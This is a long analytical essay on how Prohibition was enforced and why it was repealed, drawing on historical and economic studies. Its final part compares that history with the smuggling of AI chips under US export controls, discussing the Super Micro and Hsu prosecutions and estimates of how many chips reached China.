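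Illegal markets are not always violent, though. Olmstead sold $2 million of liquor a year with little bloodshed, and Remus built his business mainly on bribes and paperwork. But Chicago had several well-armed gangs competing for neighbouring territories, and Dever's election made police protection unreliable just as the gangs were falling out. An honest police chief may therefore have contributed to the violence in the short run.

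Bribery continued in other parts of Chicago's justice system under Dever. In 1924 and 1925 two imprisoned beer dealers, Terry Druggan and Frank Lake, reportedly paid about $20,000 to leave the county jail more or less when they liked. A federal judge sentenced the sheriff and the warden for contempt of court. A few years later Eliot Ness, who led a small federal squad against Capone's breweries, told the Chicago police about a raid in advance and invited reporters to watch. According to The Mob Museum, an officer warned Capone, and Ness found no illegal liquor in the building. He told nobody outside the squad about his later raids.

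### Did Prohibition raise the murder rate?

The recorded homicide rate in the United States rose from about 6.8 per 100,000 people in 1920 to 9.7 in 1933, and fell after repeal. These figures are weak evidence that Prohibition caused a wave of murder, though they are often the only evidence given, because the rate had been rising before 1920 and the national statistics covered only some states until 1933. Douglas Eckberg estimated the missing figures in *Estimates of Early Twentieth-Century U.S. Homicide Rates* (1995) and found that much of the apparent rise early in the century came from adding states with higher homicide rates to the count.

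Prohibition may also have prevented some murders. Drunken quarrels kill people, so if a ban reduces drinking, it should reduce those deaths, even while gangs kill more people over territory. The total number of murders shows only the net effect.

Jeffrey Miron's *Violence and the U.S. Prohibitions of Drugs and Alcohol* (1999) supports the view that bans cause murder. Miron compared the national homicide rate over most of the twentieth century with government spending on enforcing alcohol and drug bans. Homicide was higher when spending was higher, even after he adjusted for the age of the population, the economy and the use of prison. But Miron studied only one country, and many other things changed in the same decades.

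Emily Owens reached a different result in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?* (2011) by comparing states that banned alcohol at different times. She found that murder rates did not rise when states criminalized the alcohol trade, and that population changes explained most of the trend. Comparing states better separates the effect of the ban from other changes at the time. But before 1920, people in a dry state could often buy liquor legally in a neighbouring wet state, so state bans gave gangs a smaller market than national Prohibition did.

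In *Homicide in Chicago from 1890 to 1930* (2009), Mark Asbridge and Swarna Weerasinghe examined some 11,000 killings. The total homicide rate rose by 21% under Prohibition and the rate of killings unrelated to alcohol rose by 11%, while alcohol-related killings did not change significantly. They had no similar city without Prohibition to compare with Chicago, so other changes during the 1920s could account for part of the increase.

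The results conflict less than they appear to. The *Illinois Crime Survey* (1929) counted 215 gangsters killed by other gangsters between 1923 and 1926, or about 54 a year. In Chicago, which had roughly three million people, that adds 1.8 deaths per 100,000 to the annual murder rate, but spread over the whole country it adds only about 0.05. Gang wars could therefore make Chicago noticeably more dangerous while barely changing the national rate. Prohibition plausibly increased murder in some large cities, but the evidence that it did so nationally is much weaker.

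### Why Capone went to prison for tax evasion

To convict Capone of selling beer, prosecutors had to connect him personally with it. He kept his name off the property, and witnesses had good reason to fear him. A tax case required only evidence that he had received a large income and paid no tax on it. The Supreme Court had made such cases possible in 1927, when it ruled against the bootlegger Manly Sullivan, who had argued that illegal income was not taxable and that reporting it would force him to incriminate himself.

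The investigators also came from a separate organisation, Elmer Irey's intelligence unit in the Bureau of Internal Revenue, which did not depend on the Chicago police or the Prohibition force. By mid-1930 its agents had gone through about 1.7 million financial documents, according to The Mob Museum. These included ledgers recording the profits of a gambling house in Cicero, and the agents traced the bookkeeper, Leslie Shumway, who agreed to testify. Capone's tax lawyer had also given the government a letter admitting that his client had a substantial income.

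In June 1931 a grand jury charged Capone with evading tax on $123,000 of income from 1924 and about $1 million from the next five years. A week later it indicted him and 68 others on 5,000 counts under the Volstead Act, mostly using evidence from Ness's squad. Prosecutors held the liquor case in reserve because they thought jurors would be more willing to convict him of tax evasion. Many jurors bought illegal drink themselves, but few sympathised with a millionaire who paid no income tax.

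The judge, James Wilkerson, heard that Capone's men were approaching people on the jury list, and on the morning of the trial he swapped the whole panel for another judge's. The jury found Capone guilty on five counts, and Wilkerson sentenced him to eleven years in prison and fined him $50,000. Capone's organisation kept selling liquor without him until repeal. Tax charges can catch someone the police will not touch, but this case did very little to reduce the supply of beer.

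### What a permit cost in New York

Remus's account of the permit trade partly matches one from New York. *Big Bribe Paid for Permits to Withdraw Rum* (Associated Press, 1924) reports that the president of a New York drug company told the same Senate committee that bootleggers in 1921 paid $15 a case for permits to withdraw whisky.

| Recipient | Amount per case |
|---|---|
| The Prohibition director, who ran the permit office | $4.00 |
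| A friend of the Attorney General, who shared it with others | $2.00 |
| An assistant federal prosecutor | $0.50 |
| The druggist whose name was on the permit | $1.00 |
| The witness | $1.00 |
| Two middlemen who arranged the deal | $6.50 |

The witness and one of the middlemen had stood trial for conspiracy over these permits, and the jury had acquitted them. The witness told the senators that this story had not come out at the trial, where officials claimed the permits were stolen. His list is an accusation that no court confirmed. The general picture has some support, since by the end of 1921 the Prohibition Unit had dismissed 100 agents in New York for taking bribes over permits, according to The Mob Museum.

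If the list is accurate, bribing the permit office was worth much more than bribing the prosecutor. A permit made the shipment look lawful from the start. An agent or policeman who stopped the truck would find a valid document for the whisky, and the matter might never reach a prosecutor. One permit official could also cover thousands of cases of whisky, while patrolmen had to be bribed on every street and every shift.

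The middlemen kept the largest share, and the buyers could not hold them to their promises. The witness said he had paid a lawyer $5,000 on the understanding that he would not be indicted, and had asked for the money back when he was. Officials in Washington also cancelled some of the permits after the bootleggers had paid for them. Bribing people near the top of the government did not guarantee that everyone below them would cooperate.

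### Weak state enforcement, crowded courts and reluctant juries

Even a bootlegger who failed to bribe anyone had a good chance of escaping serious punishment. Supporters of the Eighteenth Amendment expected the states to do most of the daily work of enforcement, but some states hardly tried. Maryland never passed an enforcement law. New York passed one in 1921, but by the usual account about 7,000 arrests under it led to fewer than thirty convictions. Governor Al Smith signed its repeal on 1 June 1923.

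Liquor remained illegal in New York under federal law, and Smith said the state's police still had a duty to help enforce it. In practice they had much less reason to, because they could no longer bring liquor cases in state courts, and even an ordinary saloon case had to go to federal court. A few hundred federal agents could not replace the many thousands of policemen who already knew where the saloons were.

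The federal courts had too few judges to handle Prohibition cases. Prohibition agents arrested about 577,000 people between 1920 and 1930, and almost two in three were convicted, according to The Mob Museum. But most of the convictions came from guilty pleas, which courts accepted in large batches in return for small fines, in sessions that lawyers called "bargain days". For a saloonkeeper who reopened the same evening, the fine was in effect a small licence fee.

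Emory Buckner, who became the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan in 1925, tried to get around both problems by asking judges to padlock the premises instead of charging bartenders with crimes. Padlocking required no jury and cost the owner far more than the usual fine. It worked less well against a supplier who could rent another building, and a closed bar might reopen next door under a different name.

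When a case did go to trial, jurors often refused to convict. James Britt, the Prohibition Unit's lawyer, told the Senate Select Committee on Investigation of the Bureau of Internal Revenue that it was generally "practically impossible" to win a serious verdict in New York, Pennsylvania or New Jersey. He was defending the $75,000 settlement with the Fleischmann Company. One of the company's agents had sold a carload of spirits to undercover officers and was still acquitted in Connecticut.

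The Fleischmann alcohol had already been taxed $995,633 at the ordinary rate of $2.20 a gallon. The extra $4.20 a gallon for alcohol used as drink would have added about another $1.9 million. Britt also thought the law at the time did not allow that charge, so fear of juries was only part of the reason for settling. He had an interest in making the settlement look sensible. Still, the company settled for about 4% of the extra tax it might have owed under a clearer law and with a more willing jury.

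In the worst places, officials at several levels worked together. The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement cited court cases that involved the police, prosecutors and administrators of entire communities. In such a community, an honest policeman could arrest a bootlegger, only for the prosecutor to drop the case. The Commission also found evidence that politicians regularly collected money from the liquor trade to pay for their campaigns and organisations.

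### The Jones Act of 1929

Congress responded to the failures with heavier punishments. The Jones Act of March 1929 raised the maximum for making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting liquor to five years in prison and a fine of $10,000, even for a first offence. Both limits were ten times the old ones for a first conviction for making or selling liquor. Congress told judges to distinguish casual or slight violations from habitual or commercial ones, but let them treat both as serious crimes.

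The new maximum penalty mattered mainly to people who expected to be caught. For a seller with a one-in-a-hundred chance of receiving it, the expected punishment was about eighteen days in prison and a $100 fine, which was small compared with the profits of a busy speakeasy. Most defendants had never received the maximum under the old law.

A possible five-year sentence also raised the bribe a bootlegger would pay. It gave defendants a stronger reason to demand a trial instead of pleading guilty, and gave jurors who disliked Prohibition another reason to acquit. It may have deterred some large operators, but two years later the Wickersham Commission found no shortage of liquor, and thought the prices of illegal whiskey showed that enforcement against distillers was ineffective. In January 1931 Congress cut the maximum penalty for minor offences involving no more than a gallon to six months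 in prison and a $500 fine.

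## How far drinking fell, and why the ban was repealed

Liquor was still easy to find in 1931, but Americans were drinking considerably less alcohol than they had before the First World War. By most estimates, consumption was down 30 to 40% by the late 1920s. The fall had been much larger around 1920, before bootleggers built up their supply. Economists disagree about how much of the fall Prohibition caused, and historians disagree about whether the remaining demand for drink contributed much to repeal.

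### Estimating consumption from deaths and arrests

Nobody recorded illegal sales, so economists use the harm from drinking to infer how much people drank. Their main evidence is deaths from cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that usually follows years of heavy drinking. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (2003), Dills and Miron calculated that cirrhosis killed 7.3 Americans per 100,000 a year during Prohibition, compared with 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997.

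Cirrhosis deaths lag behind changes in drinking, and the lag may be longer when drinking rises than when it falls. A damaged liver partly recovers when a person stops drinking, so deaths can fall soon after consumption does, but new drinkers may take many years to become ill. Cirrhosis deaths could therefore understate a rebound in drinking during the 1920s, though Dills and Miron found only mild evidence of this difference in sixteen countries.

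Deaths from alcoholism respond faster. The annual rate fell from 5.8 per 100,000 in 1916 to 1.0 in 1920, then climbed back to 4.0 by 1927, according to figures in the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy. But bootleg liquor was sometimes poisonous, so deaths could rise even if people drank no more. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka found in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* that repeal reduced deaths from non-car accidents, which include accidental poisoning, by 11.6% in the cities where it took effect.

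It is hard to establish how many people bad liquor killed. Writing in 1991 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economist Mark Thornton quotes figures of 1,064 deaths from poisoned liquor in 1920 and 4,154 in 1925. Multiplying the alcoholism death rates by the whole population gives almost exactly the same totals, so these figures probably include all deaths from alcoholism, not just those caused by poisoned liquor.

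Arrests for drunkenness can reflect changes in drinking quickly, because a drinker can be arrested the same night. Two campaign groups surveyed police departments about these arrests: the World League Against Alcoholism, which supported Prohibition, and the Moderation League, which opposed it. Their figures mostly agree, which makes them more credible. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Dills, Jacobson and Miron) found that arrests had closely followed recorded alcohol consumption before 1920. Arrests were lowest in 1920, rose quickly for a few years, and from 1923 levelled off at 36 to 52% below their average before 1918.

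Arrest numbers also depend on whom the police chose to arrest. Officers who wanted to show that Prohibition was working might have ignored drunks, and officers under pressure to enforce it might have arrested people they would once have sent home. No adjustment can fully correct for this, because nobody recorded how many drunks the police left alone.

### How large the fall was

Warburton (*The Economic Results of Prohibition*, 1932) made the classic estimates of alcohol consumption, using death rates, arrests and production. He concluded that beer consumption per person fell by about 70% between 1911–1914 and 1927–1930, while wine rose by about 65% and spirits by about 10%. Levine and Reinarman (*From Prohibition to Regulation*, 1991) combined his estimates for 1925 and 1930 with figures for other years. The table gives their results in US gallons of pure alcohol per person aged 15 or over.

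| Year | Spirits | Wine | Beer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1925 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1930 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1945 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

On these figures, the average adult drank almost 40% less in 1930 than in 1915. Thornton says Warburton found an overall fall of only about 20%, which is hard to reconcile with a 70% fall in beer drinking, because beer had supplied most of the alcohol Americans drank.

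Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated consumption from mortality, mental health and crime statistics. They found that it fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level at the beginning of Prohibition, then rose to 60 to 70% within several years. Consumption was still at about that level immediately after repeal.

Drinking was already falling when Prohibition began, so a comparison with the years before the First World War doesn't show the effect of Prohibition alone. The federal government stopped the distilling of spirits in 1917, closed the breweries in 1918 and banned most alcohol sales from July 1919. Many states had also gone dry by then. Cirrhosis deaths had been falling slowly since 1908 and quickly since about 1916, and by 1919 they had almost reached their low point.

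Dills and Miron doubt that the earlier bans caused the whole fall, though one could reasonably treat those bans as part of the same policy and give them full credit. Some of the steepest declines in cirrhosis before 1920 were in New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, which had no state ban. Immigration had also collapsed, and the influenza epidemic of 1918 killed some people who might otherwise have died of cirrhosis.

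Dills and Miron estimated the effect of national Prohibition on the cirrhosis death rate, controlling for the previous year's rate and for other influences such as income and the age of the population. In one version of their model, Prohibition directly lowered the rate by 0.44 deaths per 100,000 people each year, and about 89% of any change in the rate carried over into the next year. The reduction was therefore 0.44 in the first year, 0.83 in the second (0.44 + 0.89 × 0.44), and about 3.2 by the fourteenth. Over the whole period, cirrhosis deaths were on average 23% lower than this version predicts they would have been without Prohibition.

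Other versions gave results from a 31% decrease to a 21% increase. The average was a decrease of 12.6%, and Dills and Miron settled on a decrease of 10 to 20%. Cirrhosis changes by less than drinking does. Dills and Miron estimate that a 1% change in drinking changes cirrhosis by 0.4 to 0.7%, so a 15% fall in cirrhosis corresponds to a fall in drinking of roughly 20 to 40%, which is closer to the fall that Miron and Zwiebel found.

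The arrest figures are less favourable to Prohibition. After adjusting for taxes, income and the number of young adults, Dills and colleagues found that Prohibition cut arrests by 20 to 30% in its first three years and had no clear effect from 1923 to 1925. But they had at most sixteen years of data, and the war, taxes, incomes and the law all changed during that time, so their effects are hard to separate.

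Some evidence from repeal, however, suggests that the ban still kept some pregnant women from drinking more in its last years. In *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2017) found that infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that legalised alcohol and by 4.7% in dry counties next to them. The most likely explanation is that some pregnant women drank more once alcohol was legal nearby. A substantial early fall in drinking and a partial recovery are well established, but I would put much less weight on any exact figure for the ban's effect at the end of the 1920s.

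### Prices and the shift from beer to spirits

The economist Irving Fisher, a leading academic supporter of Prohibition, collected prices to show that it was working. By his figures, the price of beer rose by more than 700% between 1916 and 1928, brandy by 433% and spirits by 270%. Dills and Miron point out that he ignored inflation, which they put at about 75%. Adjusted for that inflation, the price of beer rose to about four and a half times its 1916 level, and the price of spirits roughly doubled.

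Even these increases may be overstated. Warburton found a wide range of prices, some of them lower than before Prohibition. Buyers had good reason to look for cheap liquor and stock up on it, but nobody knows what they paid on average.

Beer became so expensive because it is mostly water. Suppose a bootlegger pays $900 in bribes and expected losses for each 1,000-gallon truckload, whether it holds beer or whisky. A load of beer at 4.5% contains 45 gallons of pure alcohol, so these expenses add $20 to the cost of each gallon of alcohol. A load of whisky at 45% contains 450 gallons, so they add only $2. A ban therefore favours strong, compact products, which some writers call the "iron law of prohibition".

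The pattern reversed after repeal. By 1935 Americans were getting as much alcohol from beer as from spirits, and by 1945 they were getting about 50% more from beer than from spirits. Wine consumption had risen during Prohibition because growers could lawfully sell grape concentrate, which customers turned into wine at home.

How much a price rise reduces drinking depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in the price. If whisky becomes 10% dearer and sales fall by 5%, the elasticity is −0.5. For large changes, a common approximation is

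new quantity ÷ old quantity = (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity.

Suppose a town buys 1,000 bottles of whisky a month at $1 each, and Prohibition triples the price. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, the town then buys 577 bottles a month. Drinking falls by 42%, but the sellers' monthly revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,732. If the elasticity is −1.5, the town buys 192 bottles and revenue falls to $577. So if buyers are not very sensitive to price, successful enforcement can reduce drinking and still leave the remaining bootleggers with more money for bribes.

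Studies of alcohol have found price elasticities from nearly zero for some groups to beyond −1. Dills and Miron found a smaller fall in cirrhosis than most of these would imply if prices really rose several times over. They suggest that heavy drinkers, who account for most cirrhosis, may hardly respond to price, or that prices rose less than Fisher thought. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, adds that bootleggers offset some of the cost of breaking the law by avoiding taxes and regulations. He also considers whether the ban made drinking more attractive, but the evidence for that is mostly anecdotal.

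### Did Prohibition fail because people wanted to drink?

Thornton thinks Prohibition was bound to fail. He argues that when both buyer and seller want a trade, a ban encourages new suppliers to find ways around it, and they improve with practice. The Prohibition force's annual budget rose from $4.4 million to $13.4 million during the 1920s, yet drinking increased. He thinks drinking would probably have passed its pre-Prohibition level even without repeal. The estimates in the table give little support to that prediction, since consumption barely rose between 1925 and 1930 and was still far below its 1915 level.

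Thornton also argues that even if Prohibition reduced drinking, the harm from corruption, crowded prisons and dangerous liquor could outweigh the benefit. Levine and Reinarman add that other countries reduced drinking without a ban. Australia kept alcohol legal but regulated it more tightly, and its cirrhosis death rate fell from about 9 per 100,000 in 1912 to under 4 in 1933.

The historian Jack Blocker defends Prohibition's record in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006). The United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and no legal ones ten years later. Prohibition also eliminated the old saloon. When tax records resumed after repeal, they showed annual consumption of 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person, less than half the level before Prohibition. That figure probably exaggerates the lasting effect, because the Depression left people with less money for drink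 and tax records missed whatever bootleggers still sold.

Blocker also denies that poor enforcement turned voters against the ban. Many Americans drank but wanted to stop other people from drinking, and lax enforcement suited them because they could vote for dry candidates and still buy whisky. In 1928, after eight years of bootlegging, the country elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, over Al Smith, who opposed it.

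The 1928 election is weaker evidence than Blocker suggests. Hoover's party was in office during a boom, and many Protestants would not vote for Smith because he was a Catholic. New York, and then Montana, Nevada and Wisconsin, also repealed their enforcement laws in the 1920s, before the Depression.

Still, Blocker is right that drinking did not simply return to its old level. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* also rejects the claim that Prohibition proves such bans always fail, and argues that partial bans can improve public health with acceptable drawbacks.

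### How communities learned from enforcement

García-Jimeno (2016), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, offers a different explanation for the recovery in drinking, which is that communities saw the effects of enforcement and chose to enforce the ban less. In his model, people's moral views about alcohol stay fixed, but experience changes their beliefs about how much enforcement will increase crime.

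García-Jimeno's 2011 draft of the study sets out the model in two main equations, which in simplified notation are

drinking = *w* × *k* × e^(−*s*)

extra crime = *θ* × *w* × *k* × (1 − e^(−*s*)).

Here *w* is the share of adults who want to drink, *k* is the size of the black market compared with the old legal one, *s* is the strictness of enforcement, and *θ* is how much crime results from suppressing a given amount of drinking. Residents do not know *θ*, so each year they look at the local murder rate, revise their estimate and vote on how strictly to enforce the law.

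If two towns enforce the law strictly enough to halve drinking, and both have a fully developed black market (*k* = 1), the extra crime is 0.3 × *θ* in a town where 60% of adults want to drink and 0.1 × *θ* in one where 20% do. Extra crime is three times as high in the first town, so its residents have more reason to change their minds.

The voting records fit this prediction. García-Jimeno collected alcohol referendum results from about 2,000 counties. Roughly three-quarters had voted dry before Prohibition, but only 35% did by the later votes. Opinion changed most in places with many Catholics, immigrants and young adults, groups that tended to be more tolerant of drinking.

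García-Jimeno fits the model to city records and attributes a 15% rise in the murder rate to Prohibition enforcement. He estimates that the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its former size once communities relaxed enforcement. If he is right, part of the recovery happened because communities chose to enforce the ban less, not because bootleggers evaded full enforcement.

The study has weak points. Nobody can observe *s* directly, so García-Jimeno relies on total police spending, which also paid for catching burglars and directing traffic. The estimate for murder depends on the model's assumptions, and comparisons between dry and wet states have found little effect on murder. Many of the later referendums took place during the Depression, when voters had other reasons to want legal beer. Voters probably did learn from Prohibition, but we can't tell from the votes alone how much fear of crime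 changed them.

### Why repeal came in 1933

Prohibition cost the government a great deal of tax revenue. Federal taxes on spirits fell from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929, Blocker reports, and beer taxes fell from $117 million to almost nothing. The combined loss was about 15% of federal spending in 1929. The government could afford this while the economy was booming, but income tax receipts fell by more than half between 1930 and 1932, just as millions of unemployed people needed help.

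Supporters of Prohibition had long promised that it would make the country prosperous, so the Depression badly damaged their case. Opponents now promised that legal alcohol would bring jobs and pay for relief. The union leader Matthew Woll told the Wickersham Commission that the ban was making workers distrust the government. Workers had particular reason to resent the ban, since beer had become expensive and the rich could still get good whisky.

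The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, led by the industrialist Pierre du Pont and other wealthy businessmen, campaigned throughout the 1920s. Its members disliked the power Prohibition gave the federal government, and many feared that open lawbreaking would weaken respect for property. The Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, founded in 1929, attracted hundreds of thousands of members and made it harder for Prohibition's supporters to claim they spoke for American women.

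Historians differ about how much these groups mattered. Levine and Reinarman think the Association clearly brought repeal forward. Blocker thinks the campaigners organised a change of opinion they had not created, and notes that the same arguments had persuaded few voters before 1929. The two views are compatible, because a campaign that achieved little in good times could still bring repeal forward once a crisis made people willing to listen.

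John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had supported Prohibition, announced that he had changed his mind, partly because he believed drinking had increased. The estimates suggest he was wrong. But voters and donors acted on what they believed, and they could notice an illegal bar in their neighbourhood more easily than a fall in cirrhosis.

Repeal still needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so any thirteen states could have blocked it. After Franklin Roosevelt won the 1932 election promising repeal, Congress proposed the Twenty-First Amendment in February 1933. Congress asked the states to elect special conventions instead of letting their legislatures decide, because the Anti-Saloon League, the main dry lobby, had spent decades building influence in the legislatures. Convention candidates ran openly for or against repeal, which made each election close to a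 referendum. Utah completed ratification that December.

The amendment ended the national ban but let each state keep its own, and made it unconstitutional to bring liquor into a state in violation of that state's law. Six states stayed dry at first, though most of them allowed beer. The last statewide ban ended in 1966.

### Customers, voters and the next generation

Customers gave bootleggers enough money to replace seized stills and bribe officials, which weakened enforcement even where most voters supported the ban. People who bought alcohol but voted to keep Prohibition helped to defeat enforcement without helping to repeal the law.

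Alcohol consumption changed little in the second half of the 1920s, but support for the national ban collapsed within a few years of the stock market crash, so rising demand for alcohol cannot explain the timing of repeal. Demand sustained the illegal trade, while the Depression greatly enlarged the coalition that wanted to make it legal. Some votes for repeal came from people who had no wish to drink. Taxpayers among them might have wanted the liquor revenue, and parents might have been tired of gangsters.

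The two kinds of pressure could reinforce each other. New York's withdrawal from enforcement helped its bootleggers and made the federal ban look less enforceable to everyone else.

Supporters of Prohibition expected demand to fade as habitual drinkers died off and a new generation grew up without alcohol. Thirteen years was too short to test this properly, since a drinker aged 25 in 1920 was only 38 at repeal. Meanwhile, novels and films made drinking fashionable among students, and women, few of whom had gone to saloons, began drinking in speakeasies.

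Even so, the plan did not fail completely. In 1939, 42% of Americans told pollsters they never drank, and in the late 1930s about two in five still wanted national Prohibition back. Consumption did not return to its 1915 level until around 1970. Blocker credits Prohibition with teaching many people to live without alcohol, but the Depression and the states' new licensing systems also held drinking down, and no one has convincingly separated the effects of the three.

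## Smuggled AI chips under US export controls

No government has yet tried to enforce a training ban, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China. This is the closest test so far of whether a government can control AI hardware despite strong demand. The chips are legal in most of the world, so enforcers have to find illegal sales within a very large lawful trade, as Prohibition agents did. They have a great advantage over those agents because only a few companies can make the chips. Almost every smuggled chip is first sold, apparently lawfully, to a buyer who lies about where it is going.

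### What the controls forbid

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. The requirement still applies after the chips have left the United States. A Malaysian company can lawfully buy a server built in California, but it needs a licence to send the server on to Shanghai.

The rules have changed often. Nvidia responded to the 2022 controls by designing slower chips for China that fell just outside them, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the controls to cover those too. Nvidia then made a weaker chip, the H20, which BIS restricted in April 2025. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* lists this restriction among the year's achievements, although the Trump administration agreed that summer to let H20 sales resume. BIS also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule,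 a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to extend chip licensing to most of the world.

Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences for anything much better than the H20. It then began to consider, case by case, applications to sell China the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips of 2024. An outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and a seller could send China no more than half the volume it sold to American customers. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

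Congress may soon write the Blackwell restriction into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

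Lawful H200 sales should take some customers away from smugglers and lower the prices they can charge. But these sales also make smuggling harder to prove, because an investigator who finds H200s in China has to establish which ones came in under a licence.

### The Super Micro case

The largest chip-smuggling prosecution so far involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they called a "fixer".

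The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an alleged scheme that depended on an unnamed company in Southeast Asia. Liaw and Chang told its executives to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro shipped the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives gave Super Micro's compliance staff false records showing that the servers had stayed with the buyer.

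Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They have not published a total for the servers that reached China outside those few weeks, though news reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

To keep the sales going, the conspirators had to get past inspections. When Super Micro's own auditors visited in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of the missing servers. They reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December, about seven months after the $510 million of shipments. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers from one box to another. AsiaOne's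 *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun then lied to the Commerce officer who came to inspect the servers.

The defendants also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, produced false leases and got Super Micro to lift holds on shipments, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). A seller's compliance staff can hinder smuggling by refusing to ship, but a co-founder of the company is well placed to get around them.

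News of other arrests does not seem to have frightened the group much. In March 2025, according to messages in the indictment described by Fortune (2026), an executive sent Liaw an article about chip smugglers and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with several sobbing-face emojis and continued working with Chang and Sun.

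In an earlier message, Liaw urged a customer to "run fast before May 13". The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect around then, which may explain why so many servers moved in late April and early May. If so, announcing the rule months ahead gave smugglers a reason to hurry.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export controls, to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The company stressed this in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's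 Office* (Supermicro, 2026), and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### Hsu and other smugglers

In a smaller case in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said in December 2025 that they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu falsified shipping papers to hide what the boxes contained and who would receive them, and more than $50 million came by wire transfer from China. In the same investigation, prosecutors accused other men of buying chips through intermediaries and having workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

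Hsu's methods were simpler than the dummies alleged in the Super Micro case. For most of the scheme he had no inspector to satisfy in a foreign warehouse, so a false description on a customs form was enough until investigators became suspicious.

By November 2026 the US government had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Justice and the Commerce Department (Department of Justice, 2026). In one of these, from October 2026, prosecutors accused a Californian of sending $300 million of AI servers to China, according to Constantin. Taiwanese prosecutors also charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, in August 2026 over AI servers sent to China (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026).

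The Super Micro and Taiwanese charges both involve people who worked for sellers. A salesman can earn a commission on a diverted server just as he can on any other, and he knows which explanations his company's compliance staff will accept. He may be a more useful accomplice to a smuggler than a government inspector, who might not check for the servers until months after they have gone.

### How many chips reached China

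Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company records and interviewed people in the trade. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

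The court cases make the bottom of the think tank's range look low, at least for 2025. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, a plausible price, the $510 million of servers in the indictment would contain about 10,000 chips. If prosecutors are right, one group moved as many chips in about three weeks as all smugglers did in 2024 by the lowest estimate. At that price, the full $2.5 billion would have bought about 6,250 servers containing 50,000 chips, which is consistent with the claim that the group needed thousands of dummies.

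By the same rough arithmetic as before, 10,000 H100s would take nine or ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP. The Super Micro servers could have reached it much faster if they held B200s, each of which does the work of more than two H100s. So even if BIS stopped nine in ten smuggled chips, the rest could still be enough for a training run that violated a ban, provided one buyer got most of them and could connect them in one place.

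Court cases still can't establish the total because they cover only smugglers who got caught, and a group that grows to $2.5 billion is probably easier to catch than a hundred people each moving a few servers. Some shipments may appear in both the Financial Times figure and the indictment, so adding the two could count the same chips twice. A range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips is too wide to show whether enforcement catches most smuggling or very little of it.

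### BIS's officers, budget and fines

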